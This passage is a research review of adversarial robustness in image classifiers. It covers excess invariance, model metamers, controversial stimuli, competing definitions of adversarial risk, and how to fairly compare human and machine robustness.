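Excess invariance is a clearer error, because people see a definite category in the image and the network assigns a different one. Jacobsen and colleagues looked for this error in MNIST's handwritten digits, and the same five researchers extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020).

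Networks withstand much larger perturbations on digits than on photographs, partly because nearly every pixel in MNIST is close to black or white. A program can round each pixel to black or white before classifying the image, which undoes most changes smaller than half the brightness range. But faint grey strokes can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, and rounding erases them, so the classifier receives the same image for both digits.

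To change which digit people saw, the researchers searched the training images for the most similar image of a different digit, after allowing for small rotations, shifts, slants and changes of size. They then either copied over only the groups of pixels that mattered, about 26 of the 784 pixels on average, or moved every pixel towards the other image by up to a fixed amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limits. The search did not use any of the classifiers under test.

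Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The table shows how often their answer changed.

| Change to the digit | People report a different digit |
|---|---|
| About 26 pixels | 55% |
| Up to 77 grey levels per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 77 grey levels per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 102 grey levels per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 102 grey levels per pixel, by hand | 88% |

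Tramèr and colleagues say they required at least 70% of people to agree on the new digit. At that threshold, the text of the earlier paper gives 48% and 14% for the two automatic methods it tested, rather than 55% and 21%. The higher figures probably include images on which fewer people agreed.

The researchers then tested several networks on the automatically altered digits that people had relabelled. A network counted as correct if it gave the new label. ABS, one of the robust classifiers, has a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best fits the image.

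| Network | About 26 pixels | Up to 77 grey levels | Up to 102 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| ABS with rounded pixels | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Another network comes with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, it gives the original label under every perturbation of up to 102 grey levels per pixel. Across all 100 automatically altered digits within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when someone has drawn a different digit over the old one.

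Tramèr and colleagues conclude that defences against ordinary attacks make excess invariance worse. Their best evidence is that, among networks that differed only in their adversarial training budget, those with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits. The comparison with an undefended network is weaker evidence, because how much worse the robust networks look depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, the robust networks have nearly the same scores, but the undefended one scores only 54% and 0% on the first two kinds of change, no better than several of the robust ones.

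Ordinary tests do not reveal the problem because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits, and apparently none like the altered ones. A network can therefore rely on features that happen to work within this dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changes of 102 grey levels do not remove it, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Rotating and shifting the digits during training raised agreement with people, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

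It is unclear how common excess invariance is on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because those were the only images on which anyone could train networks to withstand such large changes. They suspect that some CIFAR-10 defences, trained to withstand changes of up to 32 grey levels, are too invariant, because changes of that size can move an image into another category. They also prove that a badly chosen measure of distance forces a trade-off between the two errors, which the next section discusses.

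### Keeping the answer while the object disappears

An attacker can also search directly for large changes that leave a network's answer alone. An ordinary attack looks for an altered image x′ close to the original x, with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where f(x′) is the network's answer and y the correct category. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses both conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y.

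The search resembles PGD, but each step lowers the loss for the original category, and any image still closer than ε to the original is moved out to that distance. On CIFAR-10, objects turned into coloured noise while the attacked ResNet-18's classification stayed the same, with almost complete confidence.

Borji tested whether a second network (VGG-11) and five people could still recognise the objects. As a control, Borji also tested both on images with random noise of exactly the same L2 size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

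| Minimum L2 change (RMS, grey levels) | Attacked network | Second network | Second network, random noise | People | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 93 | 93 | 85 | 85 |
| 2.5 (12) | 100 | 96.5 | 54 | 88 | 81 |
| 5 (23) | 100 | 80 | 20 | 63 | 50 |
| 8 (37) | 100 | 64 | 15 | 37 | 44 |
| 16 (74) | 100 | 48.5 | 14.5 | 8 | 5 |

The attacked network scores 100% partly because Borji kept only images that it classified correctly before and after the attack. This selection makes little difference, since the attack almost always succeeded.

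Random noise hurt the second network far more than the designed perturbation did. Borji attributes this to the attack having to preserve the first network's answer, which prevents it from using all of the allowed change to destroy the object. The second network did slightly better at the smallest change in the table than on unaltered images, so the perturbation may also add evidence for the original category that this network can use. If so, its score of 48.5% partly measures how well such evidence transfers between networks, which makes it a poor estimate of what people can recognise.

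The human results suggest the same, but there are very few of them. The five people gave 260 usable answers, only 12 of them for the designed perturbation at its largest size. The 8% in the table is one correct answer out of those 12, and Borji's confidence interval runs up to 25%. People chose "cannot tell" on most of the other trials. It is believable that people fail at this strength, because they did no better with random noise of the same size. The data cannot show whether the designed perturbation is harder or easier for them than noise.

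The comparison with noise also gave a different result on larger photographs. Borji attacked a ResNet-152 on ten ImageNet categories and used CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, as the judge. At a minimum L2 change of 100, CLIP recognised 33% of the attacked images and 61% of those with equally strong noise. On CIFAR-10, at a change of 8, it had recognised 66% of the attacked images and 17% of the noisy ones. So these perturbations do not always leave the object more recognisable than noise does.

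An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that kept 45% accuracy under PGD was just as easy to attack in this way as an undefended one. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of the images. A detector that compared the network's internal activity with its usual activity flagged all of them, until Borji changed the attack to keep that activity normal as well. The detection rate then dropped to zero, and the attack worked almost as well as before.

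Most of these images would not meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of excess invariance, which requires the reference labeller to see another category. An image in which people recognise nothing is closer to a fooling image made from a photograph.

### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Borji's attack preserves only the final answer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used a stricter condition. They started with noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced almost the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a photograph did. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart. Each later layer receives only the previous layer's output, so all later layers also respond in nearly the same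 way, and the network gives the same answer.

If a network ignored only what people ignore, people should be able to name the object in its metamers. About 20 people per experiment tried this with sixteen categories. For ten standard networks, metamers from early stages were easy to recognise, but recognition got worse with each stage and was close to chance for the last stages. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without category labels or trained to rely less on texture had the same problem.

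Adversarial training made metamers much easier for people to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Even with adversarial training, people could not recognise all of the metamers generated from late network stages. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were.

Metamers are in one respect stronger evidence than adversarial images. The search that produces them is designed only to match the network's activity, not to make the object unrecognisable, yet people mostly cannot recognise the object in the result. This is partly because the search starts from noise. When Feather and colleagues also required the images to be smooth, people recognised more of them, though still fewer than metamers from adversarially trained networks.

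Other networks also failed to recognise the metamers that people found hard, so most of what a network wrongly ignores seems to be peculiar to that network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* searched for images that differ as much as possible from the original at a chosen layer while still activating the same output unit. Twenty-five people recognised more of the images generated from an adversarially trained network than from a standard one, but this advantage was largest when the images had to differ in their pixels and shrank when they had to differ in a deep layer. Adversarial training, which limits pixel changes, therefore seems to help least with the more abstract properties that deep layers represent.

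### Making two networks disagree

All of these tests start from a photograph or a target category and then ask whether people agree with the network. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid the need for a correct label or a perturbation budget during the search. They look for an image that one network confidently calls a 3 and another confidently calls a 7. At least one of them must be wrong, and people's answers show which. The search starts from noise and follows the gradient of a score,

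c = min{ p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) },

where p_A(3) is the probability that network A gives to the presence of a 3, and so on. The score is high only if A reports a 3 and no 7 while B reports a 7 and no 3.

The study compared nine digit classifiers with 30 people and seven CIFAR-10 classifiers with 60. People rated how likely each category was to be present, so they could also report seeing nothing, or two things at once. Images generated from pairs of standard networks meant nothing to people, so both networks were wrong. When one of the two digit classifiers had adversarial training with an L2 budget, the images showed traces of a digit, and people tended to agree with that network's classification.

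Classifiers that also learn what images of each category look like matched people's ratings best. ABS did best on digits, and JEM, a related classifier, did best on CIFAR-10, followed by two adversarially trained networks. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, however, a standard network came closest to people. No classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

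ABS was among the networks that did badly on the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues, where it agreed with people on at most 58% of the images. The two results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of images. Golan and colleagues started from noise, so a classifier could do well by not reporting digits that aren't there. Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to real digits, and classifiers that ignored those changes did badly. How human-like a classifier appears therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter picks the images.

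### Four robust networks and sixty people

Golan and colleagues synthesised images to make two adversarially trained networks disagree, but the images were often unrecognisable. Such images are weak evidence of where the networks place the boundary between, for example, a lion and a dog. Reznik and colleagues therefore generated their images with BigGAN, which turns a list of random numbers and a mixture of categories into something that resembles a photograph.

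Their search adjusted 128 of those numbers, plus two that set the mixture, until two robust networks confidently assigned the picture to different categories. It used an evolutionary algorithm that needs only the networks' outputs, so misleading gradients could not affect it. The four networks form six pairs, and for each pair the researchers went through all 56 ordered combinations of two categories out of eight. Four were animals, such as a lion and a golden retriever, and four were vehicles, such as a race car and a container ship. They kept three pictures for each combination, which gives the total of 1,008.

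Each of the 60 people judged 168 pictures, and each picture was judged by ten people. The table shows how often different predictors matched a single person's choice between the two categories. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Predictor | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on pictures aimed at it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on pictures aimed at the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
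| 17 further robust networks | 60.7–73.2% (average 67.3%) |
| One other person | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people, on pictures aimed at each network | 85.0–86.8% |

Unclear pictures do not explain the low scores in the first row. Even when all ten people agreed, the four networks matched them only 45% to 55% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched them 48% to 53% of the time, while the majority of other viewers matched them about 93% of the time. Accounting for the strength of each network's preference revealed a weak match with people for the two convolutional networks, but no reliable match for the other two.

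The four scores had to average 50%, since every choice matches one of the two networks in a pair, but a single network could have scored much higher. Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers who categorised pictures as one of the networks does, with a realistic amount of variation. That network scored 86% to 88% on the pictures aimed at it, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. In the real data, no network stood out like this, so none of the four is close to being a good model of a typical viewer.

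### What adversarial training leaves open

These results seem to conflict with evidence that perturbations designed with adversarially trained networks also change what people report. Reznik and colleagues reconcile the two by pointing out that adversarial training controls a network's outputs only for images close to the training photographs.

The distances make this plausible. Training changes each pixel value by at most 4 grey levels, which limits the L2 change to 6.1, while two photographs are typically 130 apart. On the straight line from a photograph of a lion to one of a golden retriever, training constrains the network's answer for at most the first 6 units and the last 6. The network could switch from one category to the other anywhere in the remaining 118 without losing any robust accuracy.

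Adversarial training makes networks rely more on features that people can see, but networks may still weigh those features differently than people do. For example, a network and a person may both respond to a mane and to floppy ears, yet disagree about an animal that has both.

All the networks in this study were trained adversarially with L-infinity budgets, so networks trained with L2 budgets might agree with people more. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what each category looks like, since these did best in the earlier experiments with digits and CIFAR-10. Nobody has yet tested whether such classifiers would have category boundaries closer to people's on ImageNet.

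### Could a search expose similar quirks in one person?

The pictures were designed to exploit the networks' peculiarities, not people's. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have similar peculiarities, which would stay hidden because nobody can easily search for the pictures that would expose them in a particular person.

The objection weakens the most striking figure. If a search found pictures on which two particular people disagreed, and other people then judged those pictures, the two would match the others 50% of the time on average, for the same arithmetical reason as the networks. A score near 50% therefore shows that a network differs from the typical viewer, but one person tested on pictures chosen this way might score no higher.

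Comparing the 17 further networks with individual people is fairer, because the search targeted none of those networks. They still matched a person 14 percentage points less often than another person did. Even this gap may be somewhat too large, because the 17 networks learned from the same photographs as the four targeted ones and many have a similar design, so they may share some of the weaknesses that the search exploited. The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more often than they agreed with people.

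Running the same search on a person could take about six hours for a single controversial picture. The search could try up to 11,000 pictures (22 in each of up to 500 generations), at two seconds per answer. A person would also give only a choice for each picture, rather than the precise probability a network gives. Faster methods may exist. *MAME* describes a search for metamers that adapts to human feedback. Wei and colleagues have already used their personal networks to produce digits on which two particular people disagreed unusually often, so people's category boundaries differ in ways that a search can exploit, at least for ambiguous digits. For recognisable pictures of animals and vehicles, nobody has measured how far a search aimed at one person could push that person's answers away from everyone else's.

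## How should adversarial robustness be defined if the correct label can change?

Robustness should be defined by comparing a classifier's answer to an altered image with the correct category of that altered image. Benchmarks use the category of the original photograph instead, which takes far less work because nobody has to look at the altered image. The two methods give the same result as long as no perturbation changes what the image shows. On label-changing images, such as the 727 that Bartoldson and colleagues found in CIFAR-10, the results can differ, and a benchmark may count a correct answer as an error.

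### Four definitions

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions, which differ in what the classifier's answer is compared with. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) gives a fourth. In the table, f(x) is the classifier's answer to an image x, c(x) is the correct category, and x′ is any image within the perturbation budget ε, meaning ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Adversarial risk is the share of images x for which a successful x′ exists.

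| Definition | The attacker succeeds if some x′ has |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) |
| Relative to a reference labeller | f(x′) ≠ c(x) and c(x′) = c(x) |

RobustBench uses the corrupted-instance definition of risk, and its robust accuracy is 1 minus that risk. That risk equals the error-region risk if no perturbation within the budget changes the correct category. The prediction-change risk equals both only if the classifier also labels every unaltered image correctly.

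For Suggala and colleagues, c(x) is the answer of a reference labeller, which for photographs is human vision. They treat mistakes on unaltered images as ordinary errors and subtract them:

risk = Pr[ some x′ has c(x′) = c(x) and f(x′) ≠ c(x) ] − Pr[ f(x) ≠ c(x) ].

### The same two classifiers under each definition

Suppose an image is a single number, and images are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The correct label is "light" above 0 and "dark" below 0, and an attacker can move an image by at most 0.3. A perfect classifier switches its answer at 0. A flawed one switches at 0.1, so it mislabels every image between 0 and 0.1 as dark.

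Against the perfect classifier, the attacker can push any image between −0.3 and 0.3 across the boundary. These images span a length of 0.6 in a range of length 2, so the risk is 0.30 under prediction change and under corrupted instance. But the classifier labels every moved image correctly, so the risk is 0 under the other two definitions.

For the flawed classifier, the steps are as follows:

- Prediction change: the attacker can push images between −0.2 and 0.4 across the switch at 0.1. That is 0.6 out of 2, or 0.30.
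- Corrupted instance: light images up to 0.4 can get the answer "dark", and dark images down to −0.2 can get the answer "light". That is 0.4 + 0.2 out of 2, again 0.30.
- Error region: the classifier is wrong only between 0 and 0.1. Images between −0.3 and 0.4 can reach this strip, which is 0.7 out of 2, or 0.35.
- Reference labeller: the attacker may not cross 0. Light images up to 0.4 can reach the strip, but dark images cannot. That is 0.4 out of 2, or 0.20.

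| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Reference labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, boundary at 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed, boundary at 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The definitions in the first two columns do not distinguish a perfect classifier from a flawed one. The 0.20 still includes the 5% of images that the flawed classifier gets wrong without any attack. Suggala and colleagues subtract these, which gives 0.15.

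The error-region risk of 0.35 has three components. Ordinary errors make up 0.05. Another 0.15 is excess sensitivity, because the attacker can make the classifier label images between 0.1 and 0.4 dark while they are still light. The remaining 0.15 is excess invariance, because the attacker can turn dark images between −0.3 and 0 slightly light while the classifier still labels them dark. The reference-labeller definition misses this component because it doesn't allow the attacker to change the correct category. The error-region definition therefore seems best for comparing people with machines, provided that someone can supply the correct category of the altered image.

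Diochnos and colleagues show how misleading prediction change can be when the main problem is excess invariance. In their example, the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" if ten particular bits are all 1, but a classifier has learned to require that ninety irrelevant bits also be 1. By their formula, an attacker has to flip 50 bits on average to change the classifier's output, so it looks very robust. But about five flips are enough to cause a mistake. The attacker switches on whichever of the ten relevant bits are off, which changes the correct answer to "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no".

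The definition also determines whether every recognition system must fail at some perturbation strength. Under prediction change, the replacement argument proves that any system that gives at least two answers must fail. Under the error-region definition, a system fails once the attacker can reach an input it misclassifies, so a perfect classifier never fails. Diochnos and colleagues proved that the perturbation needed to reach such an input can be small. When the input is 10,000 random bits, an attacker can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50% by changing about 117 of them. They caution that this result, like similar ones, does not cover the distributions that produce real images.

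### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Suggala and colleagues wanted to explain why some theorems imply a trade-off between accuracy and robustness although people seem to have both. Their answer is that the usual definitions penalise a classifier for correctly changing its answer. They proved that the trade-off disappears under their own definition if the reference labeller is the best possible predictor of the labels. That predictor then minimises

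ordinary risk + λ · adversarial risk

for every weight λ ≥ 0.

The condition is strong, as the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows. In that problem, the average of many weak clues is more reliable than the one strong clue, so the best possible predictor relies mainly on the weak clues. An attack that reverses them nearly always changes this predictor's answer. If this predictor is the reference labeller, the attack has changed the correct category and no longer counts as adversarial. But if the reference labeller is a person who notices only the strong clue, the same attack does count, and the trade-off returns. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains when the reference labeller is not the best predictor, and people may well not be the best predictors for photographs.

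### Why no single budget works

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perturbation budget can't separate changes that alter the correct label from changes that don't unless its measure of distance matches the reference labeller. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own category than to any image of another category.

The L2 norm is far from aligned with changes in the correct label. In one example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple takes an L2 change of only 19, about 12 grey levels RMS at the usual image size, while random noise with the same norm is imperceptible. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) reports a similar problem with MNIST handwritten digits. Leaving out the 1s, the closest pair from different categories is a 4 and a 9 at an L2 distance of 2.83. Random noise with a norm of 4.8 leaves a 4 perfectly readable.

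The proof is short. Take an image x, and let ε* be the distance to the nearest image x₂ that shows another category. If the distance is misaligned at x, there is also an image x₁ that shows the same category as x but is at least as far away as x₂. Now choose a budget:

1. If the budget is below ε*, it doesn't cover x₁. A classifier can pass the test and still get x₁ wrong, which is excess sensitivity.
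2. If the budget is above ε*, it covers x₂. A classifier that passes the test must give x₂ the category of x, which is excess invariance.

A large budget forces a mistake on x₂, but a small one only leaves a mistake on x₁ possible. The theorem shows that robustness within a fixed distance can never guarantee the absence of both faults, although a perfect classifier has neither.

A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned one is as hard as solving the recognition task. With such a distance, anyone could classify images perfectly by storing one example of each category and choosing the closest. Their requirement is so strict that ordinary distance fails it even in the example with light and dark images, where an image at 0.2 is closer to a dark one at −0.1 than to a light one at 0.9. An imperfect distance could still be much better than L2.

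### Practical remedies and their costs

Researchers can keep the perturbation budget small enough that labels rarely change. Goodfellow explains that the budget is mainly a way to avoid having people label every attacked image, which is slow and expensive. Researchers instead copy the label of each test image to everything near it. The budget should then be as large as possible without changing any image's category, whether or not people can see the perturbation. A smaller budget makes the copied labels safer but leaves more possible images untested. Researchers also can't easily tell when the budget is small enough. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 was meant to be safe but is not, and in the example with light and dark images, no budget above zero is safe for images next to the boundary.

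Setting a separate budget for each image avoids this problem. If the attacker in that example could move each image by 0.3 or by its distance from 0, whichever is smaller, the perfect classifier would have a risk of 0 and the flawed one a risk of 0.20, the same as with a reference labeller. For photographs, this would first require measuring how far each image is from another category. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, suggest using contrast as a shortcut, because low-contrast images seemed to change category at smaller perturbations than high-contrast ones. They judged this by looking at examples, and nobody has turned this plausible rule of thumb into a measurement.

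Another option is to replace the norm with a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, which compares the activity that two images produce inside a network and matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. But because LPIPS relies on a network, it also has that network's weaknesses. Addepalli and colleagues found that the usual version, based on a standard AlexNet, did not distinguish label-changing perturbations from label-preserving ones, while a version based on an adversarially trained network did.

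Bartoldson and colleagues instead had people look at the images and removed those whose correct label had changed. This fixes the unfair penalty, but people have to label images again for every new network, because each attack produces different images. It would also be better to relabel the changed images than to delete them, because researchers need images such as a horse that has turned into a dog to test for excess invariance.

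The most ambitious remedy is to change how models are trained. Ordinary adversarial training breaks down when the allowed perturbations are large. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the perturbation limit for training on CIFAR-10 from 8 to 16 grey levels, one standard method's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81% to 65%. They attribute the drop to training on images such as a frog that the attack has made look partly like a deer but that is still labelled a frog.

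Their own method trains in the ordinary way up to 12 grey levels, then alternates between two kinds of perturbation:

- PGD against the network itself tends to produce label-changing images. For these, the trainer no longer demands the original answer. The target is α·p(x) + (1 − α)·p(x″), where p(x) is the network's list of category probabilities for the photograph and p(x″) is its list for an equally or more strongly perturbed version.
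- PGD with a penalty for LPIPS distance tends to produce label-preserving images. For these, the target is the network's answer to the unaltered photograph.

With a large network, this raised accuracy at 16 grey levels from 30.9% to 35.3% against gradient-free attacks, which the researchers regard as leaving the correct label unchanged. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 85%.

The weak point is that no person labelled any of these images, so the reference labels come partly from the network itself. In a control experiment with a smaller network, removing the special treatment of both kinds of image lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 80.2% to 77.2%, but raised accuracy under a gradient attack at 16 grey levels from 22.7% to 24.9%. If those attacks change what the images show, such as turning a frog into a deer, the network with the lower score under attack is the better one;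 otherwise, the method has made the network less robust. People would need to look at the images to determine which explanation is right.

### Who decides what an image shows?

All of this assumes that c(x′) exists. Goodfellow argues that mistakes are departures from an objective standard, and that human perception is only the best available approximation to it. People fall for illusions, and ideally a machine would be harder to fool than a person. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues point out that people could never be fooled if a mistake were defined as any departure from what people answer. They used the category that people gave to the unaltered photograph as the standard, but acknowledged that it is philosophically difficult to say what a heavily edited image really shows.

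The choice matters a great deal for the experiment in which Gaziv and colleagues perturbed photographs of animals and about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category:

| Reference labeller | Who can be wrong? | What the 90% means |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer being tested | Nobody | No mistakes at all |
| The majority of other viewers after the same glance | Anyone in the minority | Mistakes only where viewers disagreed |
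| People with unlimited time | Anyone who gets only a glance | Unknown, as nobody ran this test |
| What the camera recorded | Everyone | About 90% mistakes |

Even a small overlap between the viewers and the reference labellers inflates human scores. Reznik and colleagues predicted each person's choices from the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the same picture, and were right 85.9% of the time. Including that person's own vote raised the accuracy to 88.1%.

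Defining the correct category by what the camera recorded makes it depend on the image's history as well as its pixels, even though this standard looks the most objective. If an attacker replaces the bananas, pixel by pixel, with a photograph of a crocodile, the correct answer is still "banana", although it would be "crocodile" if the same pixels had come straight from a camera pointed at a crocodile. Because the pixels alone don't determine the category, c(x′) makes no sense. Images that started as noise or came from an image generator have no camera recording to define their category.

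This standard does suit the corrupted-instance definition, where the task is to name the original's category from a damaged copy alone. That is a reasonable task, much like reading a muddy number plate, though everyone fails at it once the damage is severe enough to destroy the information. It is a different task from saying what an image shows now.

For that second task, the best standard seems to be a panel of people who are not being tested, with unlimited time and the option to say "can't tell".

 

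Such a panel allows for individual mistakes, particularly at a glance, and its disagreements show which images have no clear category. It needs experts for fine distinctions, such as Goodfellow's example of the dhole, a wild dog with its own ImageNet category that few people could name. A panel also shares whatever illusions all people have, so a machine that wasn't fooled by them would be marked wrong.

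### Attackers without a budget

For security, the budget itself may be the wrong starting point. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. They sort attackers by what the altered image must achieve:

| What the attacker needs | Example |
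|---|---|
| A change nobody can detect | No compelling case found |
| The same content, visibly altered or not | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An input that doesn't arouse suspicion | A banned person in disguise passing a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Any input that carries a certain message | Spam written inside an image |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

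Viewers of the pirated boxing match will accept cropping or a thick border, which are huge changes in any norm. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Goodfellow adds that an attacker who finds one image that works can send it repeatedly. All four definitions average over images, so they can make a system look safe when a single reusable failure is enough to defeat it.

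Without the budget, a definition of robustness still needs a standard of correctness. In the boxing example, the viewers set that standard, because the attack succeeds only if they can still follow the match. A security system, however, has to be judged by who is actually standing there. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker would prefer a disguise that fools the guards as well as the camera. If the guards' opinion were the standard, a perfect disguise would cause no error.

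Gilmer and colleagues criticize work that claims to improve security. Small perturbation budgets can still be useful for studying how vision works, but the question then is what would make a comparison with people fair.

### What a claim of human-level robustness should report

People and machines have to be given the same task. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving both the same trials and recruiting enough participants who are new to the task. The three raters in the CIFAR-10 count, who belonged to the research team, would not qualify. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises Firestone's advice to give machines human limits, give people machine limits, and adapt the task to whoever performs it. Funke and colleagues note that a perfect match is impossible, because people bring a lifetime of experience and most networks have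 no equivalent of viewing time. Researchers should therefore state the remaining differences.

Testing on one set of images is also not enough to show human-level robustness. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it scored 99.95%, compared with 88% for people. When they changed the colour of the lines, the network's accuracy dropped to about chance, while people scored 91% with white lines instead of black. Tests should therefore include kinds of damage that were not in the network's training images.

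Measured robustness depends as much on the attacker's access to the system as on the task. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, each of the four networks agreed with people much less often on pictures designed against it than on pictures designed against the others. People get a similar advantage when a study designs pictures against a network and then shows them to people. A fair comparison would either attack both through a third system, as Gaziv and colleagues did, or use the best available search against each and report how many queries and how much information about its target each search had.

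Accuracy at one budget says little about how far apart two systems are. A more useful figure is the ratio of the strengths at which they fail equally often,

ratio(q) = ε_people(q) / ε_machine(q),

where ε(q) is the strength at which a share q of answers is wrong, after correction for guessing and lapses. It should come with several values of q, since the curves may have different slopes. Measurement should also stop at the strength where the panel no longer sees the original category, because beyond that point a changed answer is not a failure.

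Finally, a report needs separate rates for the two kinds of error:

excess sensitivity = Pr[ answer changes, given that the panel's does not ],

excess invariance = Pr[ answer stays the same, given that the panel's changes ].

A classifier that always answers "dog" scores 0, the best possible, on the first measure and 1, the worst possible, on the second. Estimating both measures requires one search for images that change the system's answer and another for images that change the panel's answer, but benchmarks run only the first search.

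Li and colleagues claim that human-level robustness is no longer the main challenge for the best networks, and their experiments meet some of these conditions. People and networks chose from the same sixteen categories, and the damage was unfamiliar to the networks and not designed to fool either group. But the correct answer was always what the original photograph showed, even when stickers covered most of the object. The results therefore show that the best networks match or beat people at guessing the original category from a damaged copy. The experiments did not measure excess invariance or test adversarial attacks on people or networks.
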